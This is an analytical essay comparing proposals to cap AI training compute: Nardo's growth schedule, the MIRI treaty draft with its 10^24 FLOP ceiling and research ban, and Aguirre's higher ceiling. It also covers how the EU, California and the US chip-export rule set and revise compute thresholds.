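Nardo anticipated part of this problem and suggested measuring each model by its "effective training footprint", which is the number of operations used to train it, adjusted by several rules. If a developer builds on an existing model, the new model's footprint includes the old one's. If a developer combines several models into one system, their footprints are added together. If a major new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a particular benchmark score by a factor of r, the footprint of every model that uses it is multiplied by r.

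With the last rule, Nardo's footprint is a version of effective compute. Let *a* again be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the rule captures all of it. The largest number of operations a developer may use n years after 2022 is then:

C = 10^24 × (1.58 / a)^n

The proposal lets the number of training operations grow only if *a*, the factor by which efficiency grows each year, is below 1.58. If *a* is higher, the growth cap becomes a ceiling on training compute that falls every year. If efficiency triples each year, the permitted number of operations falls by a factor of 1.9 a year, and if efficiency rises sixfold, it falls by a factor of 3.8.

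| Year | Limit in Nardo's table | Operations allowed if a = 3 | Operations allowed if a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP |
| 2030 | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 2040 | 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^13 FLOP |

If *a* is 3, the largest training run allowed in 2026 is about a quarter the size of GPT-3's. Kimi K2.5's training run used 74 times that much compute. The last figure in the table is unrealistically low, since a single H100 performs that many operations in about a tenth of a second. No algorithms could train a useful model with so little compute, so efficiency would stop improving at that rate long before 2040. A regulator who kept measuring r at the permitted scale would notice this and lower the ceiling more slowly.

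The post switches between the two measures. Nardo compares the 58% with hardware growth and concludes that the limit would rise faster than chips improve, which is also relevant to commenters' worry about a compute overhang. That comparison works only if the limit applies to operations. Nardo's date for GPT-4 is also based on its operations, with no adjustment for its algorithms.

The delay that Nardo wanted nevertheless requires the limit to count algorithmic improvements as well as operations. If GPT-4 is treated as a run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 2022 methods, a limit on effective compute would keep developers from matching it until 2029, however quickly methods improve. If the limit covers only operations and efficiency triples each year, developers could match GPT-4 by February 2024 with a run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they could match it by June 2023.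 If efficiency gains are smaller in smaller runs, these last two dates would be later, though probably not by five years.

A cap on effective compute is therefore close to the capability limit that OpenAI suggested in May 2023, and it is about as hard to measure. Nardo's rule covers "major" algorithmic innovations but does not define "major" or mention better training data. In small-scale experiments by Patel and Han, newer model recipes made training 3.7 times as efficient over six years, or 24% a year. If r counted only those recipes, the permitted number of operations could rise by 27% a year. Newer data brought a further 12-fold gain. If that also counted as algorithmic innovation, the permitted number would have to fall by about 16% a year.

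The value of r also depends on the size of the run, because some techniques, like the one in Davidson's hypothetical example, help large runs much more than small ones. Nardo's definition refers to a particular benchmark score, and choosing a low score would make many techniques look less valuable than they are in the largest runs. The regulator would also have to find out which techniques each company uses, and companies keep many of them secret.

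Nardo left these matters open on purpose. The one-sentence target doesn't mention the footprint, and Nardo expected later consultations to amend or replace the definition.

### The 2°C comparison and its critics

Nardo modeled the target on the Paris climate agreement's goal of holding global warming well below 2°C. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about carbon taxes and nuclear power, but they can all refer to the same number and see how far the world is from it. Nardo hoped that 0.2 OOMs a year could serve the same purpose for AI, as a first step toward coordination, but named no policy for achieving it.

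The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the climate target is useful partly for its clarity. Scientists agreed well enough on how to measure global temperature before governments chose a limit. Two people could both endorse a growth cap of 0.2 OOMs a year but differ by a factor of 81 on the largest training run allowed in 2026, if one counts a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and the other ignores it. A vague measure makes it easier to win supporters, but the disagreement would return as soon as anyone tried to check compliance.

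One reader who commented on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* asked why the limit should rise every year at all, since climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade. The reader liked the idea of delaying GPT-4 to 2029 but would have preferred a conditional limit, a moratorium that lasted until researchers understood AI systems better. The reply was that the target already amounted to a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had overshot it. That addresses the next few years but doesn't explain why the limit should rise afterward. From 2029 the limit would permit models larger than GPT-4 whether or not anyone had learned to control them, and it would keep rising by a factor of 100 each decade.

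Another reader wanted the schedule to start from the current frontier instead of a point in the past. OpenAI already had GPT-4, the reader argued, so under Nardo's schedule every other developer would have to accept second-class status until 2029, and few would sign. Nardo replied that nuclear non-proliferation had worked even though the treaty let some countries keep their weapons, and repeated that starting from the present would encourage delay. The reader answered that the nuclear powers could threaten other countries with embargo or invasion, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no way to enforce a monopoly. Several countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway.

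The reader seems to have the stronger argument on enforcement, but Nardo's point about delay is still valid. The two concerns don't conflict. An anchor discourages stalling as long as later negotiations can't move it, so Nardo could have used the date of the post. The schedule would then have started at GPT-4's level in March 2023, and every later limit would have been sixteen times higher. By March 2026 it would have allowed about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for most of that year's Claude models if the limit covered only operations. Other developers could have caught up with OpenAI immediately, but nearly all the delay that Nardo had hoped for would have been lost.

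When critics pressed the issue of enforcement, the answer in the thread was that 0.2 OOMs a year was a target, not a policy, and that the 2°C climate goal had faced similar difficulties. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a developer deciding whether to hold back would want to know what happens to a rival that doesn't.

The most constructive suggestion was to limit benchmark results instead of compute. Developers could raise the average score on a basket of leading benchmarks by no more than a set percentage a year, so the limit would cover gains from larger training runs, better algorithms and fine-tuning. The reply compared this to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. It argued for keeping a direct limit on training compute and using the benchmark basket to adjust it. New benchmarks would replace old ones as uses of AI changed.

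The reader who proposed the basket later noticed that developers could escape the limit by moving into fields the basket didn't cover. To prevent this, regulators could test the large general models in each new field and use their scores as the starting point. A specialised model could then improve on those scores only at the permitted rate. The reader also thought developers would have no reason to cheat, because journals would refuse to publish results above the limit. This seems too hopeful, because AI companies make money from models whether or not a journal describes them, and a company whose scores determine next year's limit has a reason to publish low scores or none.

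Ho and colleagues have since built something like the basket, a common scale made from benchmark results. In principle, a regulator could use it to decide how much to adjust a compute limit each year. But their estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Under a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year on the growth of effective compute, training runs could grow by 58% a year at the lowest estimate, but would have to become 32 times smaller every year at the highest.

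## The MIRI treaty draft: a low ceiling that can be lowered

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a falling limit in TIME magazine in March 2023, the same week that Nardo proposed one that would rise every year. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superhuman AI. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computer clusters and training runs, put a ceiling on the compute anyone may use for training, and lower it over the following years as training algorithms became more efficient. He didn't specify how high the ceiling should start or how quickly it should fall.

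In November 2023, Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have been illegal to keep running GPT-4. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, which Miotti expected to come down as algorithms and prompting techniques improved. A new international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. The treaty doesn't specify how far the ceiling should fall when algorithms improve, and it doesn't restrict research into better algorithms.

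MIRI's own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), followed two years later and is much longer. It keeps the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but adds restrictions on research and chips. Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later.

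### Three thresholds

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is about three times the training compute of GPT-3 and one five-hundredth of Grok 4's. It equals the 2022 limit in Nardo's schedule and is less than a sixth of the 2026 limit.

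A developer who wants to train a model in the monitored range must show inspectors all the code and data. The inspectors can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities or behaviour worry them. The draft allows exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. Developers can't reduce their total by switching to a less precise number format, because the draft counts the actual operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher.

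*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that experts disagree about whether a compute threshold should include post-training (all training after the first long stage). The MIRI draft gives post-training its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, however extensive. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models are available to download, so governments can't recall them but can stop anyone from modifying them heavily.

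This second limit would have stopped some important work, such as the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero. That training took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is six times the limit and a fifth of the model's pretraining compute.

The draft's definitions have two gaps, however. They contain no rule for adding runs together, so ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be under the limit. They also define training as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, which seems to leave out the compute an older model uses to write training data for a new one. Inspectors could refuse to approve either practice in the monitored range, but the thresholds wouldn't require them to.

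### Who can change the numbers

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would decide by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general appointed by the council. The technical body could change the compute thresholds, but either government could veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

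Scher and colleagues favour the consensus rule because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But the rule makes it equally hard to lower them. If Chinese developers learned to get more out of 10^24 FLOP than American ones, China could block a lower ceiling. In practice, the draft sets a fixed ceiling that two rival governments may agree to lower. A ceiling that fell automatically unless both governments voted to stop it would avoid this problem, but someone would have to choose the rate of decline in advance, and estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to choose it with confidence.

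The technical body would at least have better evidence than outside researchers do now. It would see the code and data for every declared run above 10^22 FLOP and could test the finished models, so it could track how much capability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. It would also look for new prompting methods that make old models much more capable. The draft doesn't specify a test score or an efficiency gain that would require a lower ceiling. Its review conferences would take place every three years, rather than every year as in Miotti's treaty.

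The conditions for raising the ceiling are just as open. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These suggestions are in the paper's discussion rather than the treaty's articles, so governments could raise the ceiling for other reasons if both council members agreed.

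### Why the ceiling is below existing models

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They think setting the ceiling too high would be much worse than setting it too low, so they chose a level at which they expected models to be safe with the methods of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as this ceiling allows.

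The gap was also meant to leave room for better algorithms. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues kept the same thresholds but warned that models trained at the ceiling could be much more capable by the time an agreement took effect. That room could disappear quickly. Kimi K2.5, which was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly matched Grok 4 in January 2026. Developers could train an equally capable model under the MIRI ceiling by early 2027 if efficiency grows sixfold a year, or by about September 2027 if it grows threefold.

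The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft is milder, because companies could keep running their existing models in monitored data centres.

Because the agreement would let companies keep running existing models, there is reason to adopt it before anyone trains a dangerous one. Once such a model existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, and Scher and colleagues think that would require much more invasive monitoring. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious to them that existing models could do enough research to make superintelligence arrive substantially sooner. That judgment looks weaker now that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though METR and Tadepalli disagree about how much.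 If the agreement took effect today, companies could keep running the models that sped up this research, and inspectors would need a way to check what those models were working on.

### Restrictions on research

The low ceiling covers only training, so the draft also restricts research that would make training more effective. It lists better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered data centres, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. An international office would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general capabilities.

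Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. The first is that algorithms keep improving, which they estimate cuts the compute needed for the same model by a factor of three each year. Inspectors therefore have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities, but at that rate the allowance would have to shrink to a single H100 after about two and a half years. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers one to two years after that.

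Sudden advances are another reason. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. If the compute needed fell steadily, governments would have some warning that the agreement was failing, but they might have none before an advance of that size. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, which a limit on training compute would do little to stop.

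The restrictions on chip research also help inspectors, because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same work and is therefore easier to hide.

If the research ban worked perfectly, the ceiling wouldn't have to fall every year. Governments might need to lower it once, because companies would still have methods they had discovered but not yet used at this scale. After that, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce about the same capability each year. Scher and colleagues say some progress may continue despite the ban.

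The table shows where the ceiling would have to be after ten years to hold effective compute constant, depending on how much of the usual progress continued. If a tenth of that progress continued, ten years under the ban would bring as much as one year without it.

| Share of usual progress that continues | Ceiling after ten years, a = 3 | Ceiling after ten years, a = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
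| One tenth | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Half | 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| All | 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP |

Even if the research ban stopped half of all progress, the ceiling would fall within ten years to below 10^22 FLOP, the level under which developers can currently train without telling anyone. To keep the ceiling above that level for ten years, the ban would have to stop about 58% of the usual progress if *a* is 3 and 74% if *a* is 6. Over thirty years, it would have to stop 86% or 91%. These figures may be too pessimistic, since many methods help less in small runs and progress might have slowed anyway. Still, an agreement meant to last for decades depends much more on the research ban than on the exact ceiling.

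The compute thresholds do little to enforce the ban. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, enough to repeat the largest of Patel and Han's experiments on training data about a thousand times. Those experiments were big enough to reveal gains from better data, and nobody would have to report experiments of that size. A researcher who tested new methods this way would be breaking the law, but inspectors would have to learn of it from people because monitoring chips would not reveal it.

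Scher and colleagues also want the ban to cover advances in how finished models are run, which a ceiling on training cannot stop. However, the draft's list of restricted research includes only training methods and hardware.

### From talks to a ban in six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. An appendix describes a possible six-stage route, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

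In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. They would also begin tracking chips and developing ways to verify an agreement. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and notify each other before major training runs. In the third stage, they would negotiate the training ban and test the inspection methods. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. Researchers would then work on making superintelligence safe, and the world would build it in the final stage.

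This builds trust gradually, but it would slow AI in a single step. Companies could train models of any size through the first two stages, and probably the third, and then face a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the first three stages took three years and the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the limit would be about 60,000 times smaller than the largest run at that point. Companies would have invested on the assumption that they could keep training larger models, so they would have far more to lose than they do now.

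The delay would also undermine the technical case for the draft. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting lets chips spread, gives governments time to build secret data centres and makes it more likely that someone trains a model that is dangerous to run. The early stages, especially chip tracking, would reduce some of these risks. But a government that accepted the argument for urgency would have good reason to impose a loose ceiling during the first stage and tighten it later, and the appendix includes no such interim ceiling.

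MIRI answers the objection that political will is lacking by arguing that many policies seem impossible until shortly before governments adopt them. A crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change leaders' minds quickly. Governments might then go through the stages in months, and a finished draft would help them, but the stop would still be sudden.

### Aguirre's higher ceiling

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP that March, a thousand times higher than MIRI's and above the training compute of any model at the time. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, also wanted to cap an AI system's running speed at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations a second.

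The counting rules are broader than MIRI's. If a developer fine-tunes a model, the total includes the compute used to train the original. If a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs, the total also includes the larger model's training compute. A company therefore couldn't stay under the ceiling by using a powerful old model to train a series of new ones.

Grok 4's record run used half the compute that Aguirre's ceiling allows, and most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth. On these estimates, the ceiling wouldn't have stopped any known training run in its first year, unless Aguirre's broader counting rules raised a run's total above the limit. Companies could have kept their products and near-term plans, which would make this ceiling much easier to accept than MIRI's.

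Aguirre's ceiling would also do less. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He intends the ceiling as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing for less extreme systems. If a system combined high autonomy, broad generality and expert-level intelligence, its developer would be liable for harm even without proof of fault, and regulators would have to approve a safety plan before training began.

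Better algorithms weaken this ceiling as well. Aguirre cites a finding that the compute image-recognition systems needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and says a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for very long if the most capable AI systems improved as fast. An international agency could therefore lower the ceiling, or raise it if developers could offer very strong guarantees of safety. Aguirre's main provisions don't ban algorithmic research.

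Without such a ban, developers could match today's 10^27 FLOP run with 10^24 FLOP after 6.3 years if *a* is 3, or after 3.9 years if *a* is 6. By this measure, MIRI's lower ceiling offsets roughly four to six years of algorithmic progress. Those years may matter a great deal if superintelligence is close, but governments would have to give up far more to get them.

### Hidden training runs

A low ceiling is harder to enforce than a high one, because breaking it takes fewer chips. The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each ceiling, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that H100s run at half their peak 8-bit speed. The last column gives their rough judgment of how hard each cluster would be to find.

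| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | legal to keep unmonitored |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | may be quite hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | easy |

Anyone trying to cheat by exceeding Aguirre's ceiling in a reasonable time would need a data centre that intelligence agencies could hardly miss. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's ceiling in under two weeks, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that inspectors would find the cluster.

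The draft treaty combines several ways of detecting violations. Owners would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days, and governments could compare the registers with sales records and electricity use. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. Countries could also request inspections of suspected sites at short notice, up to twenty a year in any one country. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which both would be using anyway under the draft.

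In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling benign AI activity from dangerous activity. The best defence of the low ceiling may be that a small violation wouldn't matter much. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP are as safe as Scher and colleagues think, a secret run two or three times that size probably wouldn't produce superintelligence, and a much larger one would be easier to find. This argument weakens as algorithms improve, so it also depends on the research ban.

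### Lost benefits and the policing of research

In the conference version of the MIRI paper, Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They also accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse their new powers.

Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement, since regulators in other fields act on far smaller risks. This will not persuade a reader who thinks the chance is tiny. They also try to limit the losses by allowing existing models and specialised applications, and by letting chip production continue under supervision. But the losses would grow with time. In the first year people would lose one year's improvements in general-purpose AI, and after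 twenty years they would be using models two decades behind what developers could have built.

A low ceiling could set back alignment research, because researchers may learn more from studying stronger models or using them as assistants. This is part of the appeal of plans that keep AI advancing under control, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might not be able to solve the hard alignment problems, and that systems able to solve them might already be too dangerous to trust. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but a project that needed a much more capable general model would have to persuade both governments that the model was safe to train.

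Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here because they think capabilities will keep rising if governments limit only compute. They also think it is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international programme did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

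Far more people could contribute, though. About 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If AI systems can do more of the research, the number of experts will also become a poorer guide to how much research is possible.

The legal precedent is also uncertain. The draft cites the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons information, because much of it is already public and the same method can improve both a medical model and a general-purpose one.

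Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to track researchers and supervise data centres. They think an unrestricted race is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. As safeguards, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. But the draft lets an international office redefine restricted research as conditions change, and only the United States or China can veto its decisions. The safeguards would therefore depend heavily on how those two governments behaved.

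## How existing laws revise their compute thresholds

No government has capped training compute, so none has had to keep a cap up to date. The best available evidence on whether a government could run a moving limit comes from Europe and California, where officials have to keep reporting thresholds up to date, and from the United States' plan in early 2025 to ration AI chips by country. This evidence is only partial because a reporting threshold has smaller consequences than a limit.

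### Europe's 10^25

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a "systemic risk" model unless there is reason to think otherwise. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can place a model trained with less compute in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

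The European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU AI Act without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Under *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting a change. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

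The Act sets no separate deadline for reviewing the threshold. *Article 112* requires a yearly review of the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but the threshold comes up only in a general review of the whole Act. The first general review is due by August 2029, five years after the Act came into force. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it will have grown about 3,000-fold over those five years.

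Governments began asking for a change before the duties took effect. In January 2025, France wanted the Commission to update the threshold by that August, as Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*. By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also wanted a higher threshold. The Commission planned to brief governments that September, but Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found in April 2026 that it still hadn't committed to an update. EU legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold was still 10^25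 in December.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 captures many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A regulator that wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow, while one that wants to examine every model above a certain level of capability has to lower it as algorithms improve. Suppose both start at 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the first regulator's threshold after three years is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP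 and the second's is 3.7 × 10^23, a difference of more than 3,000-fold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act mentions algorithmic improvements but doesn't specify which of these purposes the Commission's threshold should serve.

Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. That objection is much weaker for a limit on training, which can apply to new runs only.

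### California's yearly review

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers who train a model above this threshold to publish a basic transparency report. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

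Unlike the EU, California has a fixed timetable for reviewing its compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the review clause, which requires the department to recommend changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check that it applies. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purposes. The department collected public comments until June 2026, but the State of California's list of agency reports includes no report yet, and the threshold hasn't changed.

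The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to adopt them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made changes quicker. It would have required a state agency to update the definition every year by regulation, according to the summary on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker.

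Some of the 2026 Claude models, including record-setting ones, fell below California's compute threshold, which suggests that the law may miss frontier models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as a safeguard against the opposite problem, in which the law covers more and more developers as training runs grow. The department's job is to make the definition fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it has a good argument for lowering the threshold, while France and Germany want the EU to raise its own.

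### Counting the models above each threshold

The case for raising the EU's threshold rests mostly on workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold through 2028, starting from 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable AI models.

They first projected the total compute used for AI. Historical data implied that it would grow 6.3 times a year, and another researcher's forecast implied 3.4 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of it, and those in the next tenfold band down used about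 9%. Finally, they added randomly drawn models to each band until they had used up its share of the compute, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date hardly changes in the same forecast. The table compares new models per year. Its two middle columns are approximate because they come from subtracting one year's median total from the next.

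| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. However, they had fitted the model to data that included those years, which makes the test weaker evidence. The database leaves out less notable models, which would make the counts too low, but some of its compute estimates may be too high, as they seem to have been for Claude. The Act also doesn't cover models not offered in Europe.

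Erben and colleagues also projected the number of models above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, but their intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007, so a regulator could hardly use them to plan its staffing. Even Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 77 models at the end of 2026 would be a lot of work for the Commission. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), which would mean about two models for each member of staff.

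### Thresholds tied to the largest run

A relative threshold would keep the workload steady without having to be revised. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator looks up the largest training run at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, extra reporting duties apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Developers know the threshold before they start training, and it rises the next quarter if someone completes a larger training run.

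The drawback is that models drop out of scope without becoming any safer. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, then after about 17 months a new model trained with today's record amount would be exempt from the duties. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute scale or from how close it is to the frontier. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even when better ones exist, though defenders may have better models by then too.

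A relative threshold can't slow the growth of training compute, because it rises as developers train larger models. Suppose a government used one to ban training runs larger than some multiple of the current record. If the multiple is 1 or less, nobody can legally set a new record, so the rule is a fixed ceiling. If the multiple is 1.58, a developer who trains at the limit raises the limit by 58% and can then do it again. Three such runs in a year would almost quadruple the record, which is close to the growth expected without any limit.

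A limit based on the largest training run so far would work as a growth cap only if the government updated it just once a year. Even then, an illegal run, or one in a country outside the agreement, would raise the limit for everyone if it counted as the new record. A schedule that sets the limit for each year in advance avoids this because no training run can change it.

### The American plan to ration chips

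The nearest official precedent for rationed compute is the AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips but didn't limit what American companies could do at home. The rule set no national limit for the closest US allies, gave most other countries a fixed allotment of chips, and kept China under stricter controls.

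That amount was 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country for 2025 through 2027, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 comes to about 15,800, so a country could import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 of them. Governments that made security commitments could get up to twice as much. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that approved data-centre companies would have their own allotments, which didn't count against the country's, so the actual total in a country could be much higher.

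The allotment limited a country's stock of chips rather than the size of a training run. At 40% of peak speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, or at most about six such runs a year. Any experiments would have to share the same chips, so rationing chips restricts research as well as training.

The rule also put export controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the bureau could raise or lower that threshold. The bureau also planned to review the chip allotments every year, but declined to publish figures beyond the first three years because security needs and the industry were changing.

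The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The last complaint resembles one of the objections to Nardo's schedule.

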